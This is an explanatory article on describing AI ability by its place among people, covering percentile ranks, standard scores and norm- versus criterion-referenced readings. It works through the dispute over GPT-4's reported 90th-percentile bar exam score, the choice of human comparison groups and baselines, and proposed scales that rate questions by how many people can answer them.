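# Describing AI ability by its place among people: percentiles, exam ranks, school grades and “PhD-level” claims

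## From a test score to a place among people

Companies, journalists and researchers often describe the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by where its score would place it among people who took the same test. They may say that the system outscores a certain percentage of exam candidates, matches the medallists in a contest, works at the level of a certain school year, or knows as much as someone with a doctorate. Such descriptions encourage readers to draw conclusions about what the system can do.

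The best-known exam percentile is from March 2023, when OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the US test for would-be lawyers, with a score in about the top 10 per cent of test takers. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said that their models had earned full marks on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for people under 20, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks.

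The school-grade claim is older and more modest. Around 2021 OpenAI's researchers built a set of arithmetic word problems and wrote, "A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem." According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, a group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 per cent on these problems and the company's model scored 55. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) applies the label "PhD-level" to GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which specialists average about 70 per cent and recent models score 85 to 88.

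### Raw score, percentile rank and standard score

Each of these claims is based on a raw score, the number of points or correct answers a test-taker earned, before any comparison. For example, The Korea Times' *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 450 out of 450 points on questions from Korea's 2026 college entrance exam.

To turn a raw score into a place, somebody has to choose a reference population, the group of people the system is compared with. This is also called a comparison group or, by test publishers, a "norm group". There are two common ways to state the place.

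A percentile rank is the percentage of the reference population, or norm group, that scored below a given score. New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test* explains that a pupil at the 90th percentile did better than 90 per cent of the norm group.

The standard score, usually written *z*, is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the group's mean. The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. It is calculated by squaring each person's distance from the mean, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The formula for the standard score is *z* = (*x* − *M*) / *s*, where *x* is the raw score, *M* the mean and *s* the standard deviation.

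An invented class shows how the two behave. Twenty pupils take a test of 40 questions and get these scores:

11, 17, 19, 20, 21, 22, 22, 23, 24, 25, 25, 26, 27, 28, 28, 29, 30, 31, 33, 39

An AI system takes the same test and gets 28 questions right. Thirteen of the twenty pupils scored below 28, so its percentile rank is 13/20, or 65. Two pupils also scored 28, and some publishers count half of such ties as below, which would make the percentile rank 70. The class mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 6, so *z* = (28 − 25)/6 = 0.5, meaning the system scored half a standard deviation above the mean.

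Now five pupils leave the class. It matters a good deal which five.

| Comparison group | Raw score | Percentile rank | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 pupils | 28 | 65 | 0.50 |
| After the five lowest scorers leave | 28 | 53 | 0.12 |
| After the five highest scorers leave | 28 | 87 | 1.24 |

The system's answers are the same in all three rows. A newspaper could truthfully write that it was "about average for the class" or that it "beat 87 per cent of pupils", depending only on which pupils were still enrolled.

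A single figure for "human performance" is of little use because a score's place in a group depends on the group's spread as well as its average. In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, who study AI and intelligence tests as a hobby, ask whether a model that scores 20 per cent better than the average person is level with the 60th percentile or above the geniuses. In the invented class, a score 20 per cent above the average is 30, which beats 16 of the 20 pupils. If every pupil had scored between 22 and 28, with the same average of 25, a score of 30 would beat them all.

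### Two ways to read the same result

A test result can be read as a person's place among other people or as a measure of what that person can do. Robert Glaser, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, named these two readings in a short paper in 1963. He wrote that norm-referenced measures "depend upon a relative standard", which means comparing a person's result with other people's. Criterion-referenced measures "depend upon an absolute standard of quality", which means judging what the person can do, regardless of how many others can do it. *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013), a study of language testing, quotes both definitions and summarizes the second as whether people can do things, as opposed to where they stand in a population.

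A driving test is criterion-referenced because learners pass or fail on whether they can pull out into traffic, park and stop in time, however the other candidates did. All of them may pass. A class ranking is norm-referenced because it compares pupils with each other, so someone comes first and someone comes last even if every pupil has mastered the material or none has. If learner drivers were ranked this way, the best in a group of very poor drivers would come first without being fit to hold a licence.

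James Popham, an education professor who spent much of his career on the idea, describes its origin in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the American educators' association ASCD. During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing them with earlier trainees, which suited a military that had few openings and wanted the strongest applicants. He arrived at the distinction after later working on "programmed instruction", step-by-step lessons that brought nearly every student so close to a perfect score that comparing them with one another yielded almost nothing. AI models have reached the same point on some exams. The five best models in the ranking that The Korea Times describes scored between 445 and 450 on the Korean exam questions, so their order carries very little information.

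Popham's example is a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. On the criterion-referenced reading, a pupil who gets 90 per cent right has mastered about 90 per cent of the list. On the norm-referenced reading, the same pupil may be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the norm group spelled. Popham insists that people should not call *tests* norm-referenced or criterion-referenced, since the same test allows both readings. He is right, and the point also applies to AI. Anyone can read OpenAI's 55 per cent as "solves a little over half of these word problems" or as "slightly worse than a group of 9-to-12-year-olds", and only the second reading depends on which children took the test.

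Researchers have disagreed from the start about what counts as a criterion. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, traces the dispute to Glaser's paper, which referred both to an absolute standard and to a description of the behaviour at each point of a scale, so later researchers could choose either. Many came to use "criterion" for a pass mark. Fulcher and Svalberg call this a corruption of the idea, because Glaser's criterion was actual performance in real work, and a pass mark on a test is at best a stand-in for that. For GPT-4's bar exam, the criterion in Glaser's sense would be legal work. Although "it passed" sounds like a statement about what the model can do, passing is evidence about legal work only if the exam samples that work well.

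A human title can be criterion-referenced if someone specifies what its holder must be able to do. In 1962 Glaser and Klaus gave the example of a machinist, who may be an apprentice, a journeyman or a master. Listing the tasks that a person must be able to perform at each rank gives the rank a meaning that does not depend on how many others hold it. "PhD-level" has the form of such a rank, but it is criterion-referenced only if someone has listed the tasks it requires.

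### What sort of number a score is

Percentile ranks and standard scores also differ in how much they assume about the numbers underneath. S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, laid out the usual classification in 1946. For Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, measurement means assigning numerals to things by a rule, and different rules produce different types of scale. An ordinal scale gives order but not distance. His example is the hardness of minerals, where one can tell which of two stones is harder but has no ground for saying that the gap between the first and second equals the gap between the second and third. An interval scale has equal steps as well, as temperature in Celsius does, though its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has a true zero, and on it "twice as long" or "twice as heavy" makes sense. (Stevens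 had a fourth type, the nominal scale, on which a number is merely a name, like the number on a footballer's shirt.)

He proposed telling them apart by asking which changes to the numbers leave the scale fit for its purpose. If a scale still serves its purpose after every value is squared, it is not even an interval scale. In the invented class, squaring all the scores turns 28 into 784 and 11 into 121. The pupils stay in the same order, thirteen of them are still below the system, and its percentile rank is still 65, but its standard score drops from 0.50 to 0.40. Percentile ranks need only the order of the scores, while standard scores also assume that each extra correct answer stands for the same amount of whatever the test measures.

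That assumption is doubtful for most tests. If the last questions are the hard ones, going from 20 to 21 correct answers may take much less ability than going from 38 to 39. A later version of Stevens's table, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores among the ordinal examples and standard scores, followed by a question mark, among the interval ones.

Stevens was less strict than his followers. He thought most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, but he conceded that computing means and standard deviations on them often led to fruitful results, and he asked only for caution about the conclusions. Statisticians have also attacked his classification of scales itself. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its modern users ignore both the criticisms made when it was introduced and decades of later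 work on data analysis. Even so, ranks show the order of people but not the distances between them. Percentiles have the same limit, since equal steps in percentile need not be equal steps in ability.

### Why people compare, and the three steps involved

One plain reason to compare AI systems with people is that most readers cannot interpret a raw score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions for AI systems. Seventy per cent on GPQA sounds mediocre to someone who doesn't know that specialists in the subject average about that. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault point out that, without data on people, a listener cannot tell when a model with an unimpressive-looking score outdid most people, or when most people would have beaten a model with an impressive-looking one.

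People also know a lot about what other people can do. Romero and colleagues, who are critical of most human-level claims, still want to keep humans as the reference, partly because policymakers and the public need to judge which jobs AI could take over and what risks it brings. Their more technical reason is that criterion-referenced scales for different abilities have no common unit, so nobody can compare how many two-digit numbers a person remembers with how well someone monitors their own thinking. Human populations could supply that unit, much as James Watt's horsepower let people express the power of a mill and a light bulb in the same terms.

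Familiar comparisons can mislead. A reader who hears an AI described as "a bright middle-school student" pictures a child who can also tie her shoes, follow a story and notice when a question makes no sense, even though the test covered only arithmetic word problems. Getting from the test score to that picture takes three steps, and most claims state only the conclusion.

The first step goes from performance to score. Someone chooses the questions and conditions, runs the system and marks the answers, and each choice can change the score. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks on the Korean exam with two elective subjects, Chemistry I and Life Science I, but it lost points on the broader version, which added Physics I and a social studies subject. The exam's questions and answers were also public before the models took it, so, as The Korea Times notes, nobody can rule out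 that the models had seen them in training. The Mathematical Olympiad was better protected against this, because the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit.

The second step uses a percentile rank or standard score to turn the test score into a place among a particular group of people. Full marks at the 2026 Olympiad put a model above 659 of 666 contestants, a percentile rank of 98.9 among teenagers whom their countries had picked for mathematics. Among all teenagers, the same marks would give a rank indistinguishable from 100, and both ranks are correct for the group they describe.

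The last step is to infer an ability from the place, for example that a system that scored above most candidates could do the work of a lawyer. For human candidates, this inference rests on long experience, because employers and universities have seen how people with a given exam result tend to do afterwards. A new AI system has no such record, and it may have reached the same score in a different way. When GPT-6 Astra scored 450, industry experts in Korea made roughly this objection and asked to see how models handle open-ended problems at work that have no answer key.

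## Which people make up the comparison group

GPT-4's bar exam result is the most closely argued case of placing an AI system among people. Its score of 298 out of 400 has been put at the 90th, 68th, 62nd and 45th percentiles, depending on the comparison group.

### How 298 points became the 90th percentile

The Uniform Bar Exam is a two-day, 12-hour test that most US states use to license lawyers. Half of the 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The other half come from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. The "essay" figures below cover both the essays and the practical tasks. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273 and most commonly 270.

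Two law professors, Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, tested GPT-4 on the bar exam with two colleagues from Casetext, a legal software company. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then listed GPT-4's score as 298, at the "~90th" percentile, and GPT-3.5's as 213, at the "~10th". A month later, Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) repeated the 90th percentile figure and accurately described the humans as "real-life bar exam takers", without specifying which ones.

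The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the bar exam, publishes no percentiles for it, and OpenAI cited no source for GPT-4's percentile, though it did cite sources for other exams. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the percentile to a footnote in an early draft by Katz and his colleagues, who had used a percentile chart "generally available online". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart was for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

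Martínez, a doctoral student in cognitive science at MIT, tried other groups. This is where GPT-4 falls in each, for the whole exam and for its two halves:

| Comparison group | Whole exam (298 of 400) | Multiple choice (158 of 200) | Essays (140 of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| Illinois, July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
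| First-time takers who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

### Who sits the exam in February

The February exam is no harder than the July exam, and a 298 represents the same performance on both. Reshetar (2022), who directs assessment and research at the National Conference, explains that every sitting includes some multiple-choice questions from earlier sittings. The examiners use the answers to these repeated questions to put all scores on one scale, and they then scale the essays to the multiple-choice results.

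The candidates are different. Most people take the exam for the first time in July, and many of those who fail come back in February. Reshetar gives the figures for 2019, and The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)* the number of takers:

| | February 2019 | July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People taking the multiple-choice exam | 21,316 | 45,334 |
| Share who had failed before | 62% | 23% |
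| Share taking it for the first time | 22% | 65% |
| Mean multiple-choice score, repeaters | 131.2 | 129.1 |
| Mean multiple-choice score, first-timers | 135.6 | 145.1 |

The shares add up to less than 100% because the states did not report everyone's history. First-time takers also score almost ten points lower in February than in July. Reshetar suggests that many of them had put off the July exam, or had finished law school early or late, and had difficulties of their own.

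On the Illinois chart for February, 58 per cent of takers scored below 270, the usual pass mark, compared with 37 per cent on the July chart. The "top 10 per cent" was therefore a place in a group where most people would have failed in most states. Repeaters now make up a larger share of the February group, 71 per cent in February 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *Repeat test-takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026). The same comparison today would probably give an even higher percentile.

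Both Illinois charts also predate the state's use of the Uniform Bar Exam, the exam GPT-4 took. Illinois adopted it in July 2019 and stopped publishing percentile charts at the same time. Martínez's July chart is from 2018 and his February chart is from early 2019, so the people on them took a similar exam with similar scoring. Because no official chart exists that would settle GPT-4's percentile, Martínez estimated the last two rows of the table himself.

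### Reworking the estimate

His method needs only a mean, a standard deviation and the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

According to Reshetar's figures, first-time takers in 2019 averaged 143.8 out of 200 on multiple choice. Martínez doubled this to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam, because the examiners scale the essays to the same average.

Nobody publishes the standard deviation, so Martínez worked backwards from New York's pass mark and pass rate. The normal curve gives the standard score *z* for the share of people who fell below a given score, and the formula from the previous section can be rearranged to give *s* = (*x* − *M*) / *z*. New York's pass mark is 266. If 27 per cent of first-timers fall short of it, *z* is about −0.62 and *s* is (266 − 287.6) / −0.62, or about 35, which is the standard deviation that his table of percentiles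 implies.

The rest is short. GPT-4's standard score among first-timers is

*z* = (298 − 287.6) / 35 = 0.30,

and 62 per cent of a normal distribution lies below that point.

Comparing GPT-4 only with first-timers who passed means leaving out everyone who scored below 270. That mark has a standard score of (270 − 287.6) / 35 = −0.50, so 31 per cent of first-timers fall below it and 69 per cent pass. GPT-4 outscored the passers between 270 and 298, who make up 62 − 31 = 31 per cent of all first-timers. Dividing 31 by 69 gives 0.45, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of those who passed.

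Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile among passers, but his results section and main table put it at the 45th, which matches the arithmetic. The 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300, two points above GPT-4's.

The estimate for first-timers changes little with the assumed standard deviation. It is the 64th percentile if the standard deviation is 30 instead of 35, and the 60th if it is 40. The estimate for passers changes more, from the 49th percentile at 30 to the 41st at 40, because the standard deviation also affects how many people the pass mark removes. The choice of mean matters a little too. The 143.8 covers first-timers in both sittings of 2019, but July's first-timers alone averaged 145.1, which would put GPT-4 at about the 59th percentile among them.

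The standard deviation of 35 is probably somewhat too large. Martínez's percentiles for each half of the exam imply a standard deviation of roughly 17 or 18 per half. These would add up to 35 only if nearly everyone did equally well on both halves, and Reshetar notes that a person can do well on one and badly on the other. A smaller value would raise GPT-4's percentile among those who passed by two or three points, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimate.

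Martínez uses people who pass the bar exam at the first attempt to represent qualified lawyers. But about 91 per cent of the 2019 graduates of accredited law schools passed within two years, some of them after failing at least once. Since repeaters tend to score lower, GPT-4 would probably rank a bit higher among everyone who ends up with a licence than among those who passed first time.

The 15th percentile on essays is less reliable than the others. Martínez removed everyone with an essay score below 135, as if all of them had failed the exam. But candidates can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers, as GPT-4 did. Some people who passed therefore scored below 135 on the essays, so GPT-4's true percentile among those who passed is likely to be above the 15th, though it would still be well below the middle.

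### The dispute over the essays

All of this assumes that the score of 298 points is correct. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got an accuracy of 75.6 per cent, against the original 75.7. He was much less satisfied with the essay scores, which depend on a grader's judgment.

In a real bar exam, trained graders work from a detailed scoring guide for each question. They first grade a batch of 30 anonymous essays and compare results until they agree on how to mark. Two of the original researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded GPT-4's essays themselves, comparing them with "representative good answers" that state examiners had published. Martínez points out that nobody knows what marks those answers received. The two graders also knew that a machine had written the essays. Martínez calculated that if the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4's essays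 would drop from the 42nd percentile among first-time test-takers to the 24th.

When his draft came out in May 2023, the original researchers, Katz and Bommarito, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They considered it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have hurt later students' learning.

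Neither reason answers the main objection. Discarding high essay scores makes 298 a more conservative estimate, but it doesn't change who sat the exam in February. Martínez's July chart also predates the pandemic, so any allowance for weaker recent graduates applies to the 68th percentile as much as to the 90th, and the gap between the two charts remains.

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) have a better case on the grading. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, they concede that they could not reproduce the official process, but say that they marked conservatively, that colleagues who read samples gave the same marks or higher ones, and that they put the answers online for anyone to read. The final paper reports 297 points, one fewer than OpenAI, and mainly compares this score with the states' pass marks. The highest pass mark is 273, so the essay marks would have to be very wrong for GPT-4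 to have failed, and Martínez agrees. The claim that GPT-4 passed therefore still holds, but the claim that it beat 90 per cent of test takers holds only for those who sat the February exam.

A model's percentile depends on how it is prompted as well as on the people it is compared with, as one of Martínez's own experiments shows. GPT-4 scored about 150 points when he gave it the multiple-choice questions with a bare instruction to answer, and about 164 when he used a tailored instruction that included worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Human candidates don't have this problem, or have it in a different form, since months of preparation are part of what the exam measures.

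### People who chose to take the test

Exam candidates are the most common comparison group for AI because their scores already exist. Nobody designed this group, since people take exams for their own reasons, which differ from one exam to the next.

OpenAI's table of GPT-4's exam results lists dozens of exams, most with a percentile. GPT-4 scored at about the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools, and about the 89th on the math half of the SAT, a US college admission test. These similar percentiles compare GPT-4 with different groups, since most LSAT takers have a college education and want to be lawyers, while SAT takers are teenagers with varied plans. On the American Mathematics Competitions, which attract students who like math enough to enter a contest, GPT-4 scored between the 6th and 12th percentiles on one paper and between the 45th and 66th on the other.

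Incentives also affect how hard people try. Scoring further above the pass mark on a bar exam barely benefits a candidate, so a sensible person studies until she is fairly sure of passing and then stops. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez made this point at a lawyers' event, comparing such a candidate to a runner who could go much faster but has better uses for the effort. On the LSAT, every extra point helps with admission. The same percentile on the two exams would therefore mean different things even if the same people took both.

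The missing-data problem also arises with the Chinese exam for doctors, which has 600 questions. *Large Language Models Evaluation of Medical Licensing Examination* gives three models' results on it. GPT-4 answered 434 questions correctly, against a human average of about 349. The pass mark of 360 is at the 57th percentile, and the researchers assumed a normal curve, as Martínez did. The method is shakier here because the pass mark is only 11 points above the mean, so the rounding in "57th" alone allows a standard deviation from about 59 to 68. GPT-4 is near the 90th percentile across that range, but only because its score is so far above the average.

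### Crowdworkers, specialists and single people

When no exam scores exist, researchers have to find people themselves. Romero and colleagues complain that they usually take whoever is "easy to get", such as graduate students, collaborators or people recruited online. Psychologists have long described a similar bias in their own experiments, whose subjects are mostly "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic).

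Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are cheap and quick to recruit and more varied than a university department. But workers paid a fixed sum per question earn more per hour by hurrying, so a low score may only mean that they rushed. A model that beats such a group has beaten people who had little reason to care whether their answers were right. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying for correct answers and checking for attention, so it matters whether they did.

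Specialists set a higher standard. They are also expensive, so there are usually few of them, and a specialist in one subject may be a layperson in another. For that reason, GPQA tested experts both inside and outside each question's subject. Preparation also affects scores. A bar candidate has usually just spent weeks revising, often with a paid course, whereas an experienced lawyer who sat the same paper tomorrow would meet many topics she had not thought about in years. She might well score below the recent graduates without being a worse lawyer.

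One of the most famous "human-level" figures in AI comes from a comparison group of two people. In the yearly contest for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as right if the correct category was among the program's five guesses. In 2014 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, did the task by hand. He practised on several hundred pictures, then labelled 1,500 of the test images and got 5.1 per cent wrong. A second person, who had practised less, labelled 258 images and got about 12 per cent wrong.

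Karpathy's 5.1 per cent became the standard for human error. In February 2015 researchers at Microsoft announced a program with an error rate of 4.94 per cent and said that it had surpassed human-level performance. The program had beaten one person, Karpathy, on a good run after training. If the second person's 12 per cent had become the standard, the winning program of 2014, with an error rate of 6.7 per cent, would already have been far beyond human level. Over a hundred of the categories are breeds of dog, so most people without training would have done much worse than either Karpathy or the second person.

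Karpathy's number is still good evidence of what a careful, motivated person can achieve, which is the right thing to know for some purposes. It can't give a percentile, though, because that requires a spread of scores and his is only one.

### A sample of all adults

The clearest comparison group is a random sample of a whole population, which is what large public surveys use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests reading and everyday mathematics in random samples of people aged 16 to 65 in dozens of countries. These samples include people whom exam statistics leave out, such as those who left school at 15 and those who have not used fractions since school.

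In a 2023 study, the OECD asked a panel of computer scientists which of the survey's questions the AI of the time could answer. The panel judged that it could answer about 80 per cent of the reading questions and about two-thirds of the mathematics questions. Because the OECD knows how adults at each skill level do on the same questions, it could compare AI with the whole range of adults, not just their average.

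The AI side of this comparison is weaker because no system took the test. The result summarizes expert opinion, and opinion about AI goes out of date quickly. Running current models on the questions would fix that, provided the questions had not leaked into the training data. Google DeepMind has since proposed testing AI systems and a broad sample of adults on the same tasks, and Romero and colleagues try to estimate how the entire world's population would do.

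A representative sample of adults can also mislead, because it makes almost any system look brilliant on a test of specialized knowledge. Hardly any adult who has not studied law could pass a bar exam. GPT-3.5 failed by a wide margin with 213 points, which put it at about the 2nd percentile among first-time takers, but it would presumably have ranked near the top among all adults. Representative samples suit skills that most adults need and use.

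### What a baseline has to disclose

A human baseline is the measured result of a sample of people on the same test the system took. It can be flawed even when the researchers have chosen the right kind of people. In 2025 Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines in AI evaluations. According to Romero and colleagues' summary, the review found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, people and models answering different sets of questions, and results reported without a statement of uncertainty.

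The last fault is easy to underrate. If the invented class of twenty pupils, in which the AI system had a percentile rank of 65, were a random sample from a large school year, the system's true rank in the whole year could plausibly lie anywhere between about the 41st percentile and the 85th. Reporting only "65th percentile" would overstate the precision of the estimate, even though twenty people is a respectable number for a specialist baseline.

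It is harder to notice when the model and the people answered different questions. A company may run its model on a full benchmark but pay people to answer only a subset. If that subset is easier or harder than the full benchmark, the comparison is skewed, and so is any percentile based on it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for the human results, any differences between the human and AI tests, and the test conditions, including what resources participants could use. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference.

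Under these rules, when OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, it would have had to describe the comparison group. These were people who took a slightly different exam in Illinois in February 2019, without notes, and most of them had taken the bar exam before. The figure probably would not have spread as widely with that description attached.

### Matching the group to the question

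The right comparison group depends on the question, and for some questions the choice is clear. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez advises comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers in general, and with people who passed if the percentile should show how it compares with an actual lawyer.

If the question is whether a system meets the standard for a licence, the comparison group shouldn't matter, just as it doesn't in a driving test. The relevant fact is that GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam, where most states require 270. First-time takers are a useful comparison group for judging how hard that was, or how the system compares with a typical law graduate. A February chart only compares it with people who are mostly retaking the exam, which is an odd comparison to want.

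To judge whether a system could replace a worker, the comparison group should be people who now do the work, using their usual tools and time. Among the bar exam figures, the essay percentile among passers comes closest, since lawyers write for a living and rarely answer multiple-choice questions. It is still some way from the right comparison, because the exam tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and people who have just passed it are only starting their legal careers. An employer would learn more by giving the same twenty real files to the system and to her own staff.

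A random sample of adults is the natural comparison group for telling the public how well AI does on everyday skills, such as reading a timetable or working out a discount. Specialist tests also need a comparison with specialists, because even a failing law candidate can look exceptional next to the general public. For the bar exam, one could have written that GPT-4 passed comfortably, with a total close to that of a middling new lawyer, stronger on multiple choice and weaker on essays. That description is slightly longer than "top 10 per cent", but it would not have needed correcting a year later.

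## Percentiles as a measuring scale, and a proposed replacement

Even with a well-chosen comparison group, percentiles are a poor measure of progress because they form only an ordinal scale. They put performances in order but don't show how far apart they are. When a new model climbs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, people naturally take the size of the jump as the size of the improvement, which is unsafe for large and small jumps alike.

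### Equal gains, unequal steps

Suppose people's scores on a test follow a normal distribution, and an AI system starts level with the average person and improves by one standard deviation at a time.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Percentile rank | Gain in percentile points | People who do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 34.1 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 13.6 | 1 in 44 |
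| 3 | 99.87 | 2.1 | 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 99.997 | 0.13 | 1 in 31,600 |

Every improvement is the same size in standard deviations, but someone who saw only the percentiles would think that progress had almost stopped by the third improvement.

The same thing happens in reverse below the average. If a system starts three standard deviations below the mean and gains half a standard deviation every year for twelve years, it rises from the 0.1st percentile to the 16th in the first four years, to the 84th in the next four, and to the 99.9th in the last four. Its progress is steady, but newspapers would probably report a breakthrough in the middle and a slowdown at the end.

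On the bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, and GPT-4, with 85 more points, scored at the 62nd. Another 85 points could add at most 38 percentile points. Equal steps in percentile are also misleading because they can represent very different gains in score. If scores are normally distributed, moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes a quarter of a standard deviation, and moving from the 89th to the 99th takes more than four times as much.

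Standard deviations aren't a perfect unit either, partly because test publishers often choose questions or rescale results to make scores bell-shaped. The table therefore shows only how much percentile steps can differ from another reasonable measure of the same gains.

### Where the rank stops moving

A percentile rank also has a ceiling. In the invented class of twenty pupils, the best pupil scored 39 out of 40. A system that scores 40 is at the 100th percentile and will stay there however much it improves.

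Percentiles have already failed to capture AI progress in several fields. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) that programs for the board game Go reached superhuman level in 2017 and were still getting stronger three years later. A percentile can't show that improvement, because the programs already ranked above every human. Image recognition programs had been improving beyond human level for five years by 2020, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). They had also spent over 14 years below the level of an untrained person, where they would all rank at zero, whether they guessed at random or nearly matched the worst human.

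A system's percentile stops rising once it beats everyone in the sample. This happens later in a larger sample, because the best of 100,000 people has much rarer ability than the best of twenty. Researchers can also add world champions to the group, but then the percentile describes a mixture of ordinary people and champions, and the 50th percentile no longer marks the middle of the ordinary group.

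### How wide is the human range?

Percentiles will be useful only briefly if the gap between the least and most able people is small compared with what machines could achieve, because an AI system will pass through the human range quickly. If the gap is large, they could stay useful for decades. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion post, adds that the size of the gap also affects how much time people will have between AI that matters to the economy and AI that could threaten humanity's existence.

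In *My Childhood Role Model*, published on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all towards the left, the two humans side by side, and the line continuing to the right. People usually put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends, he says. He puts them together because their brains are almost the same. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

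Yudkowsky is measuring distance "in the space of brain designs". Some people go further and conclude that an AI system, once it matches the dullest person, will need little extra work to match the cleverest. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes this by looking at performance. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. Computer programs also took a long time to get from the bottom of the human range to the top, as these estimates by AI Impacts (2020) show:

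| Task | Stretch of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | Around 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Sorting ImageNet photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

These figures are good evidence that human skill at games varies widely. For most of the second half of the twentieth century, a percentile among chess players would have been an informative way to describe chess programs. But most of the examples are games, as AI Impacts admits, and the one that isn't a game was by far the fastest. More examples are hard to add. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that tried to, changed course partly because researchers had tested some programs only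 against experts, so there is no record of when those programs passed an ordinary person.

A crossing time also depends on how fast the field is moving. Draughts programs began crossing the human range in the 1950s, on computers with very little power and with few people working on them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have had far more computing power and money. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, published by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates that these models caught up with good 13-to-14-year-old pupils between mid-2023 and mid-2024, and that by 2024 or 2025 they knew enough to answer most questions requiring graduate-level knowledge. Covering that much of a human education in a year or two doesn't take them to the top of the human range, but it makes "decades" look like a poor forecast for this kind of ability.

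AI Impacts also qualifies its own evidence. Every generation of humans carries new harmful mutations, so people would differ in ability whether or not better brains were easy to design. It compares this to breaking a random part of a machine, which makes the machine worse but doesn't show how hard it was to build or how to improve it.

The two sides are mostly measuring different things, and I think each can be right about what it measures. The similarity of human brains is a good reason to doubt that Einstein marks the upper limit of what any mind can do, so a scale for AI should have room above the best humans. But similar designs can still perform very differently. A physics department can tell Einstein from the village idiot, even if a chimpanzee may not be able to, and the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as quickly as mediocre ones despite having nearly identical bodies.

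### Rating the questions instead of the people

In theory, the crowding near the top is easy to fix by scoring the share of people who do better in powers of ten. If one person in ten does better, the score is 1. One in a hundred gives 2, and one in a thousand gives 3. The 99th and 99.9th percentiles, which look almost identical, are then a full step apart.

Two groups of researchers have built on this idea, but they first place *questions* on the scale, according to how many people could answer them, and then place AI systems by the questions they can answer. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in 2026) laid the groundwork with a method called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

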